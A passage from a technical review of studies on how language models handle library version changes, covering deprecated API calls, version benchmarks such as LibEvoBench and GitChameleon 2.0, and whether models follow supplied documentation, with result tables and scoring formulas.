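| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

The work had no deadline and most teams never responded, so the low acceptance rates don't show that most of the code was bad. Owners rejected the Python change in 51 repositories but later migrated 34 of them themselves, reusing most of the generated code in 14. The C++ changes were probably accepted more often partly because the pipeline could compile and test each project first. A wrong dependency in a Python change could pass every check and fail only when the owners deployed the program.

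Corchero and colleagues used the model for more of the editing as newer versions of it came out, but never to determine whether a result was correct. They also stopped using a model to sort projects into types, because it could assign the same project a different type on each run.

### Rules and judgment

| Approach | Correctness | Coverage | Main cost | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update bot | Depends on the project's tests | Any library with a new release | Repairs by hand | Not needed for the edit |
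| Hand-written rules | Predictable where a rule fits | Changes that the author foresaw | Expert time to write the rules | The author reads it once |
| Inferred rules | Depends on the examples | Changes with clear examples | Finding examples and checking rules | Code examples take its place |
| Pipeline with a language model | Varies widely, so it needs tests and review | Also changes without a one-to-one replacement | Building the pipeline and reviewing its output | Useful, especially in condensed form |

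A rule-based tool can make a change when the old code alone determines the new code. Moved imports, simple renames and deleted arguments usually meet this condition, provided the tool can identify the types. A language model can make these edits too, but a rule makes them the same way every time.

Other changes depend on what the program is for or how it runs. In one of MigrateLib's failed cases, the old library read a program's settings each time the program accessed them, while the new one read them only once, at import. A test that changed the settings after import failed until someone added a call to reload them. The model's input had included only the file it was editing, not the test. In other cases, the new library raised a different type of error, and someone had to decide whether to change the test to match.

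A single task can contain both sorts of change. *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models* (Alves, Montandon and Hora, 2026) studied moves between two Python testing tools, unittest and Pytest. Replacing an assertion, the line that checks a result, is almost mechanical. Shared setup code has no direct equivalent, so developers have to split it into pieces that each test requests by name. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 produced passing tests in 48.5 percent of 480 attempts.

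Agents are therefore most worth testing on changed behavior, missing replacements and facts outside the file being edited. Moved imports are still a useful basic check, but they can't separate good systems from better ones. In DepRepair's test, both models got all 23 right without documentation.

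## What do models remember about library versions without looking anything up?

Without documentation, GPT-5.5 repaired 82.1 percent of the upgrades in DepRepair's test, so it clearly remembered a good deal about those libraries. To isolate that memory, researchers give a model a short coding question without tools or documentation, then check the answer against a specific version of the library.

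### Deprecated calls in completed code

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how often models write deprecated calls. The researchers used the documentation and changelogs of eight Python libraries to collect 145 pairs of a deprecated API and its replacement. One pair is `torch.lstsq`, PyTorch's deprecated function for solving least-squares problems, and its replacement, `torch.linalg.lstsq`. They then searched public code for functions that used either API of a pair, and found 9,022 with the deprecated API ("outdated" code) and 19,103 with the replacement ("current" code). They cut each function off just before the call and asked seven models to write the next line.

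A completion could use the deprecated API, its replacement or something else. The deprecated usage rate ignores the completions that used something else:

```
deprecated usage rate = deprecated / (deprecated + replacement)
```

| Code before the gap | Completions that used either API | Deprecated usage rate, seven models | Deprecated usage rate, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 8–22% | 70–90% | 85.7% |
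| Current | 10–24% | 9–18% | 17.8% |

The models mostly followed the style of the code they were given. When they used either a deprecated API or its replacement, they usually chose the same one as the original developer. Writing a deprecated call isn't always a mistake, because outdated code may come from a project with an old version of the library, where the call works and its replacement may not exist yet. Wang and colleagues did not check which version each project used, so their rate measures how often models write deprecated calls, not how often they make errors.

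The small number of relevant completions also makes the rate easy to misread. Across both kinds of code, 37.4 percent of the GPT-3.5 completions that used either the deprecated API or its replacement used the deprecated one. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as the share of all API calls that GPT-3.5 generated. But only 13.2 percent of its completions used either API, so about 5 percent of all its completions used the deprecated one. Completions that used neither could still be correct. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a program has to check whether an object is close enough to its goal. Of five completions, one used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement, and three did the check with other functions.

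Larger models did no better on this measure. Across three sizes of CodeGen, an early family of coding models, the rate rose from 24.9 percent for the smallest to 34.2 percent for the largest, although the largest also used one of the two expected APIs more often.

### Why old usage persists

Wang and colleagues attribute the deprecated calls first to training. Public repositories contain old and new calls, and model developers do not filter out the old ones. When a model writes code, it picks a likely continuation without separate information about which calls are deprecated. The researchers could read the probabilities in six of the seven models. These models gave the deprecated API a significantly higher probability than its replacement after outdated code, and a lower one after current code.

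The type of change also matters. PyTorch's maintainers moved many linear algebra functions to a new module without changing how to call them, so the surrounding code gives a model few clues about which name to use. The deprecated usage rate was about 50 to 70 percent for PyTorch but below 20 percent for NumPy and scikit-learn. Wang and colleagues measured how similar the code around old calls was to the code around new calls in each library, and found that the rate generally rose with similarity. The relationship is loose, though, since the plotting library Seaborn had the least similar surrounding code of the eight libraries and still reached rates of 20 to 60 percent.

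The problem also appears in Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, a somewhat newer small model. Liu and colleagues tested it on the same 145 pairs, along with StarCoder2 3B and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B from the earlier study. They sampled five completions from each model for each piece of code, and each model wrote the deprecated call at least once for 76 to 81 of the APIs. The researchers then tried to suppress these calls with further training, a technique called machine unlearning. This was considerably harder for APIs deprecated after the model's training cutoff, which fits the training-data explanation, since the model would have learned the old call as normal, recommended usage.

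Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes the same imbalance from a toolmaker's perspective. An established tool may have ten years of tutorials, forum answers and repositories behind it, while its replacement has six months of announcements and updated documentation. When Microsoft tested an agent with a new command-line tool for starting SharePoint Framework projects, the agent ignored it and wrote the old generator's command from memory. When the testers told it to use the new tool, it concluded that they had been imprecise and chose the old one again. Microsoft suspects that a generic name makes this worse, because "the SharePoint CLI" could describe either tool. The post doesn't give the model or the number of runs, so it can't show how common the problem is.

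Models show the same preference for well-documented releases when they write version numbers. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to label every imported library with a version. Depending on the model, the median version came out 9 to 31 months before the training cutoff, with GPT-5.4 at about 16 months. The models also converged on a few releases. For Requests, a library for sending web requests, 75 percent of the labels named version 2.31.0, although there are more than 50 releases.

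These researchers also attribute the lag to versions that have been out for years appearing in far more documentation and dependency files than recent ones. The age of the questions may have contributed, since three quarters dated from 2020 to 2022. But it can't be the whole explanation, because several models' median choices dated from 2023.

### How LibEvoBench tests memory of versions

A deprecated usage rate covers only known pairs of old and new APIs and doesn't depend on the installed version. LibEvoBench, which Cipollone and colleagues published in June 2026, contains about 124,000 questions on specific versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The researchers selected 29 versions, ten each of PyTorch and NumPy and nine of SciPy, based on how often public projects pin them.

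The questions belong to three tasks:

- API calling. The model fills in a missing call in real code, taken from a project that pins a known version.
- API identification. The model receives a module, a version and a description of a function, and has to name the function. For example, the function in `scipy.fft` that computes the inverse fast Hankel transform is `ifht`.
- Signature recall. The model receives the full name of a function and a version, and has to write out its parameters.

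The API calling task has four levels of context. In one example, a program prints "Compiling model ..." and continues with `model = torch.` and a gap, where the correct call is `torch.compile`.

| Level | What the model receives | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The code | The call |
| L1 | The code and a description of the function without its name | The call |
| L2 | The same as L1, plus a comment such as `# requires: torch==2.2` | The call |
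| L3 | The code, the version and the function's name | The parameters |

To grade the answers, the researchers built a lookup table with a row for every API and a column for every version. An API counts as present in a version only if the official documentation lists it and a program can find it in the installed package. If maintainers drop an API from the documentation but leave it in the package, it counts as absent from then on. The researchers couldn't decide 3.4 percent of the cells because the two sources conflicted too much. Another table lists each function's parameters in each version.

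With these tables, a program can sort every answer without human judgment. Suppose the right answer is `torch.linalg.lstsq`, in a version whose documentation no longer lists `torch.lstsq`:

| Answer | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.linalg.lstsq` | Correct | It is the expected function |
| `torch.linalg.solve` | Invalid | It exists in this version but is a different function |
| `torch.lstsq` | Anachronistic | It exists only in other versions |
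| `torch.linalg.least_squares` | Unknown | It appears in no version in the table |

Parameters can be correct, anachronistic or unknown. Anachronistic parameters can be stale or premature, but those for the newest version in the table can only be stale, because the table contains nothing newer.

### Stable and evolving APIs

Cipollone and colleagues call an API stable if it exists with the same signature in every version they cover, and evolving if maintainers added, removed or modified it across those versions. They tested thirteen models with reasoning switched off. The table shows average scores out of 100 for six of them. SEUS is the benchmark's combined score.

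| Model | Stable | Evolving | Difference | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

All thirteen models scored lower on evolving APIs than on stable ones. The gap was small for the oldest versions and widened toward the newest, while scores on stable APIs hardly changed. Larger versions of Qwen3.5 scored higher overall, but all three sizes declined by almost the same amount on recent library versions. Three models showed the same pattern on Django, aiohttp and Transformers, which are Python libraries for websites, web requests and language models.

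The gap between models' scores on stable and evolving APIs depends heavily on the task. When GPT-5.4 filled in PyTorch calls from a description, it scored 87.2 percent on stable APIs and 85.3 percent on evolving ones, a difference within the margin of error. When it had to recall the parameters of SciPy functions, it scored 98.0 percent on stable APIs and 81.2 percent on evolving ones. A developer usually needs only a few of a function's parameters, so a model that can't list them all may still write a correct call.

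The types of error differ in the same way. These are the results for evolving APIs in PyTorch:

| Model and task | Correct | Invalid | Anachronistic | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, function names at L2 | 86.4% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, function names at L2 | 77.1% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4, signature recall | 86.8% | – | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, signature recall | 85.3% | – | 6.8% | 7.9% |

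Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the decline comes from confusion between versions rather than invented APIs. Their figures support this only in part. Nearly half of the wrong parameters belonged to another version, but almost none of the wrong function names did. The models usually named a different real function or one that doesn't exist. The researchers suggest that models fall back on common functions that exist in most versions, which would hide their ignorance of the version. This is a plausible reason for naming a different real function, but it doesn't explain why models named functions that don't exist.

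### What context and reasoning change

Adding the function's description (the step from L0 to L1) raised scores by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues treat this as evidence that documentation helps, but the description contains neither the function's name nor its parameters. Part of the gain may come from showing the model what the missing line should do, since several calls can fit the same gap. A notice that an API has changed is a different test, because it can conflict with what the model remembers. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) studies this conflict.

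Naming the version (the step from L1 to L2) made almost no difference. On evolving PyTorch APIs, scores rose by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell by 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers therefore call the models "version-oblivious". The comparison may be a little harsh, because it covers only function names. If few of the wrong names come from other versions, naming the version can correct few errors. Parameters would be a better test, but the signature questions always include the version, so there is no result without it to compare.

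The researchers also repeated the PyTorch questions with reasoning switched on for three models. Scores rose, more for evolving APIs than for stable ones, but the gap between the two still widened for more recent versions.

| Gap between stable and evolving APIs, oldest to newest version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 to 24.8 points | 5.2 to 21.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 to 20.2 points | 5.5 to 17.8 points |
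| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 to 11.5 points | 4.7 to 10.9 points |

When the models used reasoning, naming the library version raised their scores by 1.7 to 2.8 points, so they made a little use of that information. Reasoning can help a model choose between things it knows, but not supply a parameter it never learned.

The training cutoff explains only part of why models do worse on recent versions. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every version in the benchmark, yet their gap still grew toward the newest versions. For models with earlier cutoffs, scores on evolving APIs fell by 4.8 points across the versions released before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

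Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code existed for each version at training time. This explanation agrees with the lag in version numbers and with Microsoft's account. It also means the gap partly reflects how rare an API is, because a function that maintainers added last year is both evolving and rare, while a stable function has been in use for the whole period. The benchmark compares APIs from the same release, but that doesn't separate the effect of a change from the effect of having fewer examples.

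The code for the API-calling task comes from public repositories, so some of it was probably in the training data. The researchers point out that memorized code would not explain why scores fall for newer versions or why the other two tasks, which don't use this code, show the same pattern. They acknowledge that they can't rule out some influence from memorization.

### How the combined score works

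The Software Evolution Understanding Score, or SEUS, rewards models that do well on both stable and evolving APIs and are consistent across versions. For a version v, let S_v be the score on stable APIs and E_v the score on evolving ones. The calculation is:

```
B_v  = 2 × S_v × E_v / (S_v + E_v)

SEUS = average over all libraries and tasks of
       [ mean of B_v
         − 0.5 × standard deviation of E_v across versions
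         − 0.5 × anachronism rate on evolving APIs ]
```

B_v is the harmonic mean of a model's scores on evolving and stable APIs. It lies closer to the lower score, so a high score on stable APIs can't make up for weak knowledge of evolving ones.

For GPT-5.4, the averages are 92.0 and 86.4:

```
2 × 92.0 × 86.4 / (92.0 + 86.4) ≈ 89.1
89.1 − 2.0 − 1.0 = 86.1
```

The reported score is 86.0. The small difference arises because the benchmark calculates the harmonic mean separately for each version, library and task before averaging. The penalties of 2.0 and 1.0 already include the factor of 0.5, so GPT-5.4's scores on evolving APIs had a standard deviation of about 4 points across versions, and about 2 percent of its answers on those APIs were anachronistic.

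GPT-5.5 has almost the same harmonic mean but ranks lower, mostly because its scores varied more between versions. Such cases are rare, and the ranking of the models barely changed across 25 combinations of weights for the two penalties. The anachronism penalty is especially small, between 0.9 and 1.8 points for all thirteen models. SEUS therefore mainly measures how many APIs a model knows, with a small correction for mixing up versions.

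### Running the code

LibEvoBench compares names without running the answers. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) tests "version-conditioned generation", which means writing code that works with a stated version of a library. Its 328 small Python problems, which took more than 350 hours to write, cover breaking changes in 26 libraries. Each problem names a version, and held-out tests run the answer with exactly that version installed. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training, and the challenge is to write code for the right one.

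The best-known commercial models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 48 to 51 percent of the problems in one attempt. Gemini 3 Flash, added later, reached 55.2 percent. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) had already reported most of these results in *GitChameleon*, so the models are older than the 2026 publication date suggests.

Four models took both this test and LibEvoBench:

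| Model | LibEvoBench, evolving APIs | GitChameleon 2.0, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7 | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5 | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.8 | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5 | 55.2% |

GitChameleon's scores are lower partly because a model has to write working code for a whole problem, whereas in LibEvoBench it gives one name or a list of parameters. A model can know the right function and still write code that fails for another reason. GitChameleon has no comparison group of problems about unchanged functions, so we can't tell from its results how many failures were related to library versions.

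Misra and colleagues also measured the API hit rate, the share of answers that call every API named in the reference solution. Across 19 models, this rate correlated only moderately with the share of problems solved (0.392), and the correlation was not statistically significant. GPT-4.5 called the expected APIs in 52.8 percent of its answers but solved only 40.8 percent of the problems. GPT-4o called them less often, in 46.5 percent of its answers, but solved 49.1 percent of the problems.

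An answer can contain the expected name and still fail because the arguments or the rest of the code are wrong. It can also work without that name, since many tasks have more than one reasonable solution. In the glob upgrade, for example, `glob.sync()` and `globSync()` do the same thing.

A deprecated call still runs, but using it goes against the maintainers' advice. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore reports two scores, a lenient one that allows deprecated APIs and a strict one that does not. On its migration tasks, the system with the best strict score reached 50.0 percent on that measure and 80.5 percent on the lenient one. The lenient score may be enough for someone who needs a working program today, but someone preparing for the next major release needs the strict one.

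GitChameleon's tests sometimes check for names too. One problem requires a violin plot in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the argument `bw=1.5`, which was deprecated in that version. The answer failed with an assertion error that listed `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` as replacements. Assertion errors usually come from a test and not from the library, so the test may have rejected the argument name even if the plot would have been fine.

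Running the code with a single version can also fail to test version knowledge, because the same answer may work in both the old and the new version. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces VersionExec, a test that runs answers in both versions and drops every task whose solution passes in both, so the remaining tasks depend on the version. This selection makes the test more precise, but its scores then measure performance on difficult cases rather than on a model's ordinary work.

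### Does memory matter if an agent can look things up?

Cipollone and colleagues chose to test models without tools because an agent writes hundreds of calls per file in one pass, and they think it looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. If they are right, an agent with full access to documentation would make many of the same mistakes as a model without it. The study did not test agents, which the researchers leave to future work.

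In one small test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had web search and time to reason on 16,444 PyTorch questions, all of which named the version. It never searched. Without reasoning, it had got 77.1 percent of the evolving APIs right when the version was named, so searching would probably have improved some of its answers. But the prompt described the model as a code completion assistant and told it to output only the missing text. An agent doing a whole upgrade works under very different instructions, so this result is weak evidence of how often agents look things up in practice.

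Microsoft's SharePoint case involves an actual agent, and it suggests that noticing a possible gap in its knowledge may not be enough to make a model check. In its written reasoning, the model raised the possibility that a new standalone tool might exist, then concluded without checking that the established one was still the standard approach. If this is common, Cipollone and colleagues are too optimistic about what models do when they are uncertain.

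Their own results also contain evidence against the argument. About three fifths of the wrong function names in Claude Sonnet 4.6's PyTorch code were unknown, meaning they appeared in no version of the library. For GPT-5.4, the share was about a third. Calls to such functions normally raise an error, so an agent that runs its code would notice many of these mistakes without having to doubt its memory first.

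Misra and colleagues measured how much seeing such errors helps. When an answer failed, they showed the model the error from a simple visible test and let it try again. The share of problems solved on the held-out tests rose from 48.5 to 63.4 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 48.8 to 65.9 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a model can correct many errors that it would not have avoided from memory. The visible test missed some errors, since GPT-4.1 passed it on 76.8 percent of the problems after the second attempt but passed the held-out tests on only 63.4 percent.

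Memory probably matters most for silent failures. LibEvoBench covers few of these because it compares only the names of functions and parameters, and a change like scikit-learn's new default value for `gamma` leaves those names the same. GitChameleon 2.0 does include changes in behavior. On the first attempt, models scored 55 to 65 percent on them, compared with 25 to 50 percent on newly added features. However, changes in behavior were the benchmark's rarest category, so this result is based on few problems.

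## Do models follow current documentation when it is put in front of them?

An agent that finds the right documentation still has to use it correctly. To study this step on its own, researchers put the documentation in the prompt and check whether the model's code reflects the new information.

### Conflicts between context and memory

A model's context is everything in its current input, such as the user's request, the existing code and any documentation. A conflict between context and memory arises when the context contradicts the answer that the model would have given without it. Suppose a model normally calls `sorted` to put a list in order, and the prompt announces that Python no longer has this function. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, sort the possible answers into three groups:

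- From memory: the code still calls `sorted`.
- From the supplied text: the code respects the notice.
- Other: the code fits neither description, for example because it mixes the old function with its announced replacement.

The groups show which source an answer agrees with, not whether the answer is correct. If the notice is true, code that calls `sorted` will crash. If the notice is false or describes a version the project doesn't use, the answer from memory is the one that runs. An answer in any group can also contain an unrelated mistake.

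The classification uses only the code, so it can be wrong about how the model arrived at an answer. Code without `sorted` counts as following the notice even if the model would have chosen another method on its second attempt without the notice.

### Invented deprecations

Bae and colleagues tested three small versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They gave each model short Python problems and recorded which functions and operators it used. They then repeated the problems with an invented notice that Python had either removed one of those functions or operators, or deprecated one of the functions and replaced it with an identical one that had `new_` in front of the old name.

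| Notice | Answer from | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | Memory | 94.9% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| | Supplied text | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Operator removed | Memory | 94.7% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| | Supplied text | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Function replaced | Memory | 83.3% | 75.8% | 52.2% |
| | Supplied text | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| | Other | 14.8% | 14.8% | 22.1% |

All three models answered mostly from memory. Larger models followed the notice more often, but the same study found the reverse for factual questions. When a prompt named the wrong capital for a country, the 1B model repeated it 47.7 percent of the time and the 8B model 0.5 percent. The paper's general conclusion that larger models rely more on memory therefore doesn't fit its results for code.

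Answers that followed the notice didn't always work. To grade them, the researchers made the old function raise an error and, where there was a replacement, made the new name work. About four fifths of the 8B model's answers that followed the notice passed when the function had been removed, but only 55 percent passed when it had been replaced. This model tried to follow the notice more often when the notice named a replacement, but the share of all its answers that followed the notice and worked was 14.1 percent in both cases.

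These notices are an odd test of how models treat documentation, because Python is very unlikely to remove a basic operator and a sensible programmer might also disregard such an announcement. The notices about replacements also described the old function only as deprecated, so an answer that kept it wasn't clearly wrong.

### Looking for the conflict inside the model

Bae and colleagues also examined whether a model's internal state shows which source it is about to use. Each layer of a model turns its input into a list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers as the model began its answer, then used them to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to choose between two labels, here "memory" and "supplied text". If such a simple method works, the numbers must represent the source fairly directly.

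Probes trained and tested on code reached 99 to 100 percent accuracy in most layers. But half of the code prompts contained a conflict and half did not, and a probe could have told them apart by learning to recognize the wording of a notice.

In a harder test, a probe trained on factual questions did no better than guessing on code at most layers. The 80.65 percent in the paper's abstract is the best result from this test, at one layer of the 8B model. Two neighboring layers reached 63 and 73 percent, and the 1B and 3B models never got above 61 percent. The models seem to represent conflicts about facts and code mostly in different ways, with some overlap in the largest model.

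The researchers then tried to steer the models toward one source by adding a fixed list of numbers to the internal state or subtracting it. Using a probe trained on factual questions, they changed the source of the 8B model's code in 12.6 percent of attempts. The abstract describes the 12.6 percent as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table lists it as the plain success rate. Steering toward memory worked in 25.0 percent of attempts and toward the supplied text in 9.2 percent, so the method is far from a practical way to make a model follow documentation.

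### Real updates with real documentation

*When LLMs Lag Behind*, published in April 2026, used 270 real changes to Python libraries instead of invented notices. Maintainers released all of them after December 2023, when the tested models' training data ended. The changes consist of 45 deprecations or removals, 128 modified APIs and 97 new APIs. SciPy accounts for 118 of the 270.

The researchers tested eleven models: three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, three of CodeLlama, four of a DeepSeek-R1 version based on Qwen, and GPT-4o mini. They asked each model to write a short program demonstrating the changed API. In one condition, the prompt contained only an update notice, for example that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and users should use `numpy.histogram` instead. The other condition added the official documentation, including the function's parameters and usage notes.

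The paper uses two rates:

```
adoption rate   = answers that adopt the update at least partly
                  / all answers

executable rate = answers that adopt the update and run without an error
                  / answers that adopt the update at least partly
```

GPT-5 mini judged whether each answer adopted the update, and its judgments matched human labels in 91.4 percent of 1,000 cases. The researchers then ran the answers that did with the library version that introduced the change. They left out the other answers because a program that ignores the update may still run well with an older function.

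The abstract describes the executable rate as a share of all generated code, which doesn't match this definition. The last row below gives the share of all 2,970 answers that both adopted the update and ran, calculated from the paper's detailed counts. The first two rows are averages that weight each model and each type of change equally.

| | Notice alone | Notice and documentation | With added reasoning and self-reflection |
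|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 74.64% | 92.87% | about 95% |
| Executable rate | 42.55% | 66.36% | about 74% |
| Adopted and ran, share of all answers | 33.7% | 57.6% | 67.1% |

Documentation made the largest difference. With a notice alone, a quarter of the answers didn't use the update. Most of the rest failed to run, which is unsurprising because a notice that a function exists doesn't necessarily include how to call it.

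In the last column, the model was prompted to reason about the documentation and then check that its code no longer used the old function, gave the new one all its required parameters, and contained no invented arguments. The paper reports an 11.33 percent improvement in the executable rate, which is a relative gain from 66.36 to about 74 percent. Most of the gain came from self-reflection, even though the models couldn't run their code and had to find mistakes by rereading it.

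Modified APIs were the hardest type of change. With documentation, models adopted 87.14 percent of these updates, and 58.19 percent of the answers that adopted them ran. A modified API keeps its name while its parameters change, so a model can easily revert to the version it was trained on. Deprecations were easier, probably because many of the recommended replacements were older functions already in the models' training data.

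For some models, documentation reduced the number of working answers about modified APIs. GPT-4o mini produced 94 working answers out of 128 with the notice alone and 87 with documentation added. CodeLlama 13B's count fell from 44 to 17, then rose to 77 with reasoning and self-reflection. GPT-4o mini was still the best model overall. Across all three types of change, it adopted the update and produced running code in 72 percent of cases with documentation and 80 percent with reasoning and self-reflection.

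The researchers treat a successful run as a sign of full correctness, but they did not test what the programs computed. A program that ran without error and gave a wrong result would count as a success.

### Ignoring, misusing and inventing

A model given documentation can still ignore it, adopt the new API but misuse it, or invent an API that exists in no version. *When LLMs Lag Behind* classified the failures that remained with documentation, reasoning and self-reflection, again using GPT-5 mini. It found 195 answers that didn't adopt the update and 781 that adopted it but failed to run.

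Among the 195 answers, the most common problem was that the model ignored the update entirely (42.1 percent). Another 16.4 percent used only the old API, and 12.3 percent mixed old and new. Nearly all of the answers concerned modified APIs, where a typical answer called the right function but left out the changed parameter.

In one case, the documentation described NumPy's new function `numpy.unique_values`, but GPT-4o mini called the older `np.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. This does not demonstrate the new function, but `np.unique` still exists and the program works, so the answer might be acceptable in a real project.

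The models misused the updated function much more often than they ignored the update. Of the 781 answers that failed to run, 26.6 percent passed wrong parameters and 16 percent made a false assumption about what the function does or returns. Another 47.9 percent failed for reasons unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors. The executable rate therefore understates how well these models follow documentation, because it also counts their ordinary programming mistakes.

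By comparison, models rarely invented whole functions. The paper reports that they made up an API in 63 percent of the 19 cases where they failed to adopt a newly added one, or about 12 of 1,067 answers. Models also invented smaller details. For a SciPy function that computes integrals, GPT-4o mini set the method to `genz-malek`, apparently a misspelling of the valid option `genz-malik`.

An agent can discover some of these failures more easily than others. Invented functions and many wrong parameters cause errors, but code that doesn't follow the documentation may run without any sign of a problem until the maintainers remove the old API.

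*To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that misuse was the main problem. It gave models the exact specification of every function that a task required, so a failed search cannot explain the misuse. DeepSeek-V3, a large model from late 2024, solved 29.95 percent of tasks with the library numba-cuda without documentation and 39.04 percent with it. With ndonnx, a library for array calculations, its success rate rose from 27.22 to 37.87 percent.

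In one failure that Zhang and colleagues describe, a smaller model had to multiply every element of an array by a number. The specification of `ndonnx.multiply` required at least one input to be an ndonnx array, and the prompt also described `ndonnx.asarray`, which does the conversion. The model skipped the conversion, and the program crashed. In another failure, the model passed one argument to `ndonnx.where`, although the specification listed three.

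### Which information helps

The specifications in that study contained signatures and descriptions but no examples, which may partly explain the small gains. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of information about 856 new or modified Python APIs. For each model, they kept only tasks that the model had failed three times without documentation and that a stronger model could solve with documentation. The main results are for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model.

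| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

Examples helped most because they show which function to call and how to call it. The explanations probably did so badly because an answer passed only if it called the intended function, and the explanations, like the descriptions in LibEvoBench's prompts, don't have to include that function's name.

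The best combination depended on the type of change. For new functions, adding the name and parameters to the examples hardly mattered (68.5 against 69.1 percent). For functions with a changed signature, it raised the score from 61.2 to 71.4 percent. An example shows one valid call, but not which of the parameters the model remembers have been removed. The difference appeared in all six models in the study, the largest of which had 32 billion weights.

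Irrelevant material reduced the benefit. When Liu and colleagues replaced the hand-picked information with the five closest matches from a search, the score fell from 71.4 to 51.0 percent. Part of the loss came from searches that missed the right function, but the score also fell by 6.4 points on tasks where every search found it. In DepRepair's test, raw release notes and guides had a similar effect on GPT-5.5, a much stronger model.

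Models can also learn to use documentation better. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model further on tasks about some APIs and tested it on others. Its score rose from 71.3 to as much as 85.3 percent with documentation but stayed below 3 percent without it. The training had therefore improved how the model used documentation without teaching it the new APIs. The share of answers in which the model wrote its own version of a function instead of calling the documented one fell from 6.9 to 0.3 percent.

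### Do stronger models have the same problem?

*That's Deprecated!* and *When LLMs Lag Behind* both tested small or old models, using single prompts with no way for the model to run its code or look anything up. The newer studies discussed here tested much stronger models, but none repeated either experiment. Their results suggest that strong models rarely ignore a short, clear text but still make mistakes when applying longer or more complicated material.

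The evidence on short texts comes from factual questions. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each question, such as a wrong name for a film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false claim 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the models answered before seeing the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent, and the models kept their own answers more often for well-known subjects.

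The high rate shows that memory rarely stopped these models from using the text, though following it was not a good result here because the sentences were false. The drop after a first answer may matter for coding agents, which often read documentation only after writing a call that failed. This study did not test whether the same effect occurs with code.

The prompt's instructions also affect how often a model follows a supplied passage. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models news-style passages, some of them false, about events before and after their training cutoffs. For events before the cutoff, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7 percent of the time when the prompt let it use both the passage and its own knowledge. The rate rose to 74.8 percent when the prompt told it to check the passage and answer from it. For events after the cutoff, the rate was above 91 percent with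 either prompt.

Without a passage about these later events, the six models in the study answered at most 10 percent of the questions correctly. With a true passage and the first prompt, GPT-5.1 answered 86.9 percent correctly. API changes are probably harder, because a model that missed a change has usually learned the earlier version and can fall back on it, whereas it has no old answer for an event absent from its training data.

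*Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (Rasyidi and Faiz, 2026) tested strong models on code using three releases (0.43, 1.3 and 2.0) of Qiskit, a Python library for quantum computing. When a model's code worked in the release it was written for but failed in a newer one, the model received the code, the error and a summary of the breaking changes, and had one attempt to fix the code. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

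| Model | Successful repairs for 2.0 | Successful repairs for 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 of 14 | 6 of 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26 of 26 | 1 of 71 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 6 of 6 | 11 of 48 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19 of 20 | 7 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 of 22 | 3 of 61 |

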